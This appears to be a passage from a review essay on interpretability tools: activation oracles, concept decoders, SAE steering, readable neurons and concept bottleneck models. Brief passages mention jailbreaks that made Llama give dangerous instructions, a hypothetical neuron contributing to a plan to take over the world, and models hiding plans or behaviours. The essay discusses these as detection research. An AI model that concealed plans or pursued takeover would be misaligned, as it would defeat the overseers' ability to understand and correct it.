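Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to prevent this during training. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had Claude write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. Training an oracle to answer these questions from the activations of the first part raised its score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Other changes raised the score to 0.435, but the oracle still frequently invented details.

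Asking the same question repeatedly helps identify unreliable answers. In Bauer and colleagues' test with secret words, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping an answer only when at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the cases. This rule discards roughly 60% of the correct answers, and it can't detect a wrong inference that the oracle makes every time.

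### Answers that pass through a list of concepts

Predictive concept decoders restrict what the describing model can see. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built one for Llama 3.1 8B. An encoder keeps the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts for each token, and a decoder answers the user's question from those concepts alone:

a′ = W₂ × TopK(W₁a + b).

Here a is the activation, W₁ and b give each concept a score, and W₂ turns the 16 scores that TopK keeps into input for the decoder. The encoder never receives the question, so the question can't affect which concepts it selects. The encoder learns to pick useful concepts because the decoder has to predict the next stretch of text from them. The researchers then train the decoder to answer questions.

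The restriction hurts performance more on some tasks than on others. In one test, Huang and colleagues used jailbreaks to make Llama give dangerous instructions and checked whether the decoder's answers revealed the harmful request. When the jailbreak disguised the request as a dream, the decoder succeeded in 50% of cases, compared with less than 30% for LatentQA and for asking Llama directly. With a more complicated jailbreak, removing the restriction more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

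Users can also check an answer against the active concepts. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half of the answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the strongest concepts included legal contexts. That description also covered full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active in many texts unrelated to liability. The question also suggested that the assistant might be protecting itself.

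They had stronger evidence in the case of an arithmetic mistake. Llama often claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. About 30% of the decoder's answers mentioned times and dates, and as a date, 9/11 does come after 9/9. Date-related concepts were among the strongest more than 90% of the time. In 2024, a team including several of the same researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons in Llama corrects the error.

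## Whether comprehensibility, control and faithfulness can be had together

Explanations in plain sentences are easy to read, but they often contain invented details. A full printout of a layer's activations has the opposite problem, since it leaves nothing out and nobody can follow it. Three premises suggest that readers will always face some version of this choice:

- A comprehensible explanation uses a few units that people can name.
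- A model's computation need not divide into such units.
- Whatever an explanation leaves out or renames makes it less faithful.

The first premise is true of what a person can keep in mind at one time. But programmers understand programs of many thousands of lines, because they can check one function and then treat it as a single step. An explanation of a network could also have levels, although the summary at each level would need its own test. People can also learn new concepts, as the grandmasters may have done with AlphaZero's.

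The second premise is only about what is possible. Training neither rewards nor prevents a network's use of units that people can name, so researchers have to measure how far a particular model's computation divides into such units.

The third premise treats incompleteness and mislabeling as the same fault. An explanation that lists two causes and gives their combined share of an effect as 85% is incomplete, but it can still be entirely true. Mislabeling a cause is worse because readers can't detect the error from the numbers.

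### What each extra unit adds

Omissions are easier to judge from a curve showing how much of an effect is explained as components are added. Suppose four directions that nobody can name account for 60, 25, 10 and 5% of an effect, such as a model's preference for one answer over another, while four concepts with familiar names account for 35, 30, 20 and 15% of it.

| Units in the explanation | Directions without names | Named concepts |
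|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 35% |
| 2 | 85% | 65% |
| 3 | 95% | 85% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Using named concepts reduces the share of the effect captured by 25 percentage points with one unit, 20 with two and 10 with three. A user who needs 85% of the effect can still get it with named concepts by reading three units instead of two.

The curve assumes that effects add up. In the earlier example, a neuron adds 5 to a verdict and a later component subtracts 2, for a net effect of 3. The neuron alone accounts for 5/3, or 167%, of that effect, and the curve falls when the later component is included. If two parts back each other up, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both get a share of zero.

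Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measured one point on the trade-off between using fewer neurons and preserving a model's predictions. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs (the experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. In each layer, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the others to zero. This raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

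This average could hide serious damage to rare behaviour. If the original loss were 2, the rise would be 0.058. Spreading that rise evenly across all tokens would lower the probability of each correct token by about 6%. If the whole rise fell on 1% of tokens, the loss on each would go up by 5.8, and the probability of the correct token would fall by a factor of about 330.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and counted the neurons that each one needed per token. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. It also rose in the three other families of ordinary models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1. Part of the rise may come from the test itself, because larger models have a lower loss to begin with, so 2.9% of it is a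 smaller allowance.

An explanation with 286,000 neurons is too large for anyone to read. But it covers everything that goes into predicting a token, and most users ask narrower questions. About 200 neurons were enough for the grammar task that Arora and colleagues studied.

### When the user brings the concept

Targeting a user's concept can conflict with faithfulness even if the concept is clear, because a probe can detect a concept that the model doesn't use.

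Suppose a model approves loans for applicants with high incomes and rejects everyone else. Half of the applicants have high incomes. Of these, 80% live in wealthy districts, compared with 20% of the others. An auditor who suspects that the model favours wealthy districts trains a probe to detect them, and it works perfectly because the applications include addresses. The probe's reading matches the model's decision in 80% of cases, although the address plays no part in any decision. The auditor can discover this by comparing applicants with the same income in different districts, but not by improving the probe.

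The same risk affects tools that make general assumptions about what concepts are like. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) object that many tools for image classifiers assume that each concept belongs to one class, covers a small part of the picture or matches human expectations. Such a tool will tend to return concepts that fit its assumptions.

This conflict matters only for claims about the model. If the auditor wanted to sort applications by district, the probe would be a good tool.

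### Whether readable features steer better

Users who want control may also want to change the model's behaviour. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with more comprehensible features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of five designs, six sparsity levels and three language models. They measured comprehensibility with an automated detection test, and steering with AxBench's ratings on 100 features from each SAE.

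They then compared the SAEs in all 4,005 possible pairs. A pair agrees if the SAE with the more comprehensible features also steers better. Without ties, the measure of correlation, Kendall's τ, is

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.

Overall, τ was 0.298, so about 65% of pairs agreed and 35% disagreed. The link was clearest among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token (τ = 0.54). Among SAEs with about 520 or 820 active features per token, τ was slightly negative, but with only 15 SAEs in each group, this could easily be chance.

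A weak positive correlation between how readable an SAE is and how well it steers gives little reason for choosing the most readable SAE for steering. It is also evidence against a conflict between readability and steering, since a conflict would have made the correlation negative.

The link is probably weak partly because where a feature fires is a poor guide to its effect on the output, even when the feature is a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John", whether it refers to the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

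Wang and colleagues therefore selected features by their effect on the output. They amplified one feature at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most probable next tokens. Steering with the features that changed it most raised the average score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. They report an average improvement of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, but the average scores for the three models are only 13–41% higher than with that method. Keeping the best of several feature groups for each SAE may also have inflated the gains.

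After selection, the correlation fell to −0.069, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that comprehensibility is irrelevant for the features that steer best, and perhaps even harmful. But this is the correlation between comprehensibility and the percentage gain from selection, not the steering score after it. If selection raised a more comprehensible SAE's steering score from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less comprehensible one's from 0.10 to 0.20, both would gain 100%. Comprehensibility wouldn't predict the gain, but the more comprehensible SAE would still steer twice as well.

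### Whether neurons are readable after all

One reply to the conflict argument is that researchers have been using the wrong units. If people could read a model's own neurons, they would not need a second network to translate the activations and would avoid the errors it introduces.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this is largely the case. Cammarata had helped establish the opposite view with a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed shape. According to Hindustan Times, the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. This is better evidence than a new label alone, because "pointed" also predicts which images the neuron doesn't fire for.

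Cammarata blames InceptionV1's least readable neurons on flaws in its architecture. In a model of the same size, trained on the same data but with later architectural improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata suggests that most of the neurons that still seem to mix concepts are the result of "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related patterns during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

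The main figures for language models come from two audits. In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand 2–4%. In GPT-2 XL, Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to describe the same model's neurons and counted only 1.7% of them as interpretable.

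The blog thezvi points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models, and one counts neurons while the other counts poles. The comparison within GPT-2 XL avoids these differences, but its two figures still measure different things. The 1.7% is the share of neurons whose written descriptions scored well enough on the 2023 project's most generous measure. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test, for example because the description is vague or doesn't fit the neuron's weaker activity. Sampling error matters little here, since the margin for 70% of 500 neurons is only about 4 points.

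Cammarata calls the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one meaning. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines. One researcher might count one meaning here and another three. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system designed to split neurons into separate meanings, and one version of it averaged about five per neuron at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

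Nanda thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still mix concepts, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Nanda also doubts that labelled neurons could guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times reports a deliberately absurd example in which a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Labels for individual neurons don't describe what neurons do in combination, and the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token form about 41 billion pairs.

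Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact. They also found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The neuron for "John" is not one of these cases, because it promotes the same word in both settings. These results make a readable account of factual recall more plausible, but a plan that a model was hiding might be much harder to recognise from its parts.

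Tigges and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that readable neurons can also be faithful, because they tested both properties at once. Research agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and a judge used the description to simulate the neuron's activity token by token. Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse, and the simulated activity repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. A description that only sounded plausible would not have done this. But the 73% applies to strong activity, where neurons have most of their influence, and to one neuron at a time. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really have several unrelated roles.

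There are two further doubts about how widely these results apply. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens into groups first, but it hasn't repeated the check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one purpose of this research was to anticipate behaviour in situations that nobody has seen. Descriptions that researchers write and test on ordinary text may fail in those situations.

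### Models built from readable concepts

Developers can also try to avoid the conflict by building a model that has to use readable concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, as *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it, one part g turns the input x into a list of concept scores ĉ, and another part f makes the prediction ŷ from those scores alone:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ).

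A bird classifier might have scores for concepts such as a yellow belly, a striped wing and a curved beak. Developers need training examples labelled with every concept as well as the species. In return, a user can see which concepts led to a prediction and correct a wrong score to see whether the prediction changes.

Information can reach such a model's prediction only through the concepts, so the model seems faithful by design. However, the scores are usually probabilities, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that their exact values can carry information beyond how likely the concept is to be present. Suppose two equally common species both have yellow bellies, and g gives one a score of 0.91 for "yellow belly" and the other 0.97. Then f can tell the species apart from this score alone, while a reader would see only that both birds have yellow bellies.

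This is called leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as the information that the scores ĉ add about the answer y once the true yes-or-no concepts c are known:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is the remaining uncertainty. In the example, knowing that the belly is yellow leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species. The score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1 bit. A score can also leak information about a different concept, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some designs include a bypass, through which information reaches the prediction without passing through any named concept.

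Leakage makes both explanations and corrections unreliable. If a user who is sure that the belly is yellow raises the score from 0.91 to 1, f may switch to the other species, because 1 is closer to that species' usual score of 0.97.

Leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly reduce the model's performance, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. The paper's test trains two simple classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true concept labels and one from the model's scores. In the example of the two birds, the labels allow 50% accuracy and the scores 100%. If the scores allow higher accuracy than the labels, they contain information beyond the concepts. An older test keeps only concepts that are irrelevant to the task, and *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) shows that a model can still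 reach high accuracy with them.

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before f receives it. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* reports that leakage still occurs with yes-or-no concepts, although it is weaker. Rounding also reduces accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. In the example, f would have to guess between the two species until somebody added a concept that separates them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out more generally that the chosen concepts limit how far a model can be both accurate and interpretable. To recover the lost accuracy, designers have given each concept a longer list of numbers, but this tends to increase leakage.

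So the conflict remains in concept bottleneck models, but in a different form. An incomplete list of concepts makes an explanation of an existing model less faithful, whereas it makes a bottleneck model less accurate or, if the concept scores leak extra information, makes the labels describe the scores less accurately.

FaCT, an image classifier built by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, uses concepts that several classes share. A user can trace each concept exactly, both to its contribution to the final score and to the parts of the image that produced it. Surrogate faithfulness tests for this sort of explanation. FaCT's concepts were more consistent from image to image than those of earlier tools, and users found them more interpretable. The model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, remained competitive.

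These results are good evidence that the conflict is weaker than the argument suggests, at least for classifying images. But people can still give a concept the wrong name, even with exact tracing. And someone auditing an existing chatbot can't use this method, because it requires building the model around the concepts from the start.

### Dividing the work between tools

Comprehensibility, control and faithfulness conflict most when one explanation has to provide all three. An auditor can instead use an untargeted tool to form a hypothesis, a targeted tool to measure the proposed feature and an intervention to check the hypothesis.

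Suppose the auditor of the loan model starts without any suspicion and looks through SAE features or neuron descriptions for anything that differs between approved and rejected applications. The descriptions have to be readable, but some can be wrong. The auditor finds a difference in a feature whose description mentions wealthy districts. With 16,000 features, about 800 would pass a test at the usual 5% level by chance alone, so the auditor should check whether the difference also appears in new applications.

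Next, the auditor defines "wealthy district", labels some applications and trains a probe on examples in which district and income vary separately. The probe gives a score with a known rate of false alarms. The results in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) support switching to a probe at this point. Neurons chosen to detect harmful text without training on labelled examples generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on such examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training.

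For the intervention, the auditor changes the address in an application but not the income. If the decision never changes, the model represents the district without using it, and the hypothesis is wrong, even if the probe is accurate. If the decision changes, the auditor can edit the activation along the probe's direction and compare the result with that of a random edit of the same size. If the edit along the probe's direction has no effect, this suggests that the probe reads the district in a place or direction that the model doesn't use for this decision.

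An auditor can use the measurement and the intervention to reject a bad hypothesis, but not to come up with one that the first tool missed. The auditor is more likely to find it by running a second untargeted tool of a different kind, such as neuron descriptions alongside an SAE.
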